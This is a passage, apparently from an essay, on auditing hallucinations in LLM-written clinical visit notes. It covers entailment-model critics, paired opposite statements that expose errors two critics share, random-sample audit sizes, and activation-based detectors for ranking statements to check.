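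Small entailment models fall between rules and large language models. Kumar and colleagues organised one into a map of claims and evidence. It found 92.7% of errors in text grounded in a source, about as many as a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries that paraphrased the source, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, close to chance. Visit notes paraphrase constantly, so it would be a poor substitute for a language model in checking them.

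Comparing two critics' answers can also reveal some of their shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, exactly one of which was true. For the discharge summary, the pair could be "He was taking warfarin at discharge" and "He was not taking warfarin at discharge". If both critics accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", this test exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the dataset. The test cannot expose a shared error when both critics accept the false statement and reject the true one. Two critics that read only the admission note would do this if the man had stopped taking warfarin by discharge.

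Finding such errors requires a person to check text that no critic flagged. That text needs to be selected at random, because doctors' complaints and corrections reveal only the errors that somebody noticed. The internist's blind review of accepted claims in the cardiology study would work on notes too, but it would be slow because errors are rare. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the critic misses a fifth of them, about 0.3% of the unflagged sentences are wrong. An auditor would have to check around 3,400 sentences to find ten errors, which would take nearly 140 hours at the pace of the clinicians in *VeriFact*. Finding no errors in 1,000 sentences would not be very reassuring, since that would happen about 5% of the time even at this error rate.

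Auditors could find more errors per hour by concentrating on allergies, drugs and doses, but they would also need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. If the models are open-weight, their internal activity can help auditors choose which sentences to check. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank statements that two models had both accepted. In the top-ranked tenth, 31% to 48% of the statements were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. The detector did much worse on datasets it had not been trained on, so a hospital would need labelled examples from its own notes. Auditors would have to read whole consultations to look for omissions.

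The auditor also needs better evidence than the models had. If the transcript wrongly says "hydralazine", a clinician who compares the note only with the transcript will see the same word in both and pass it. The auditor should therefore check part of the sample against the recording or the prescription, or with the patient.
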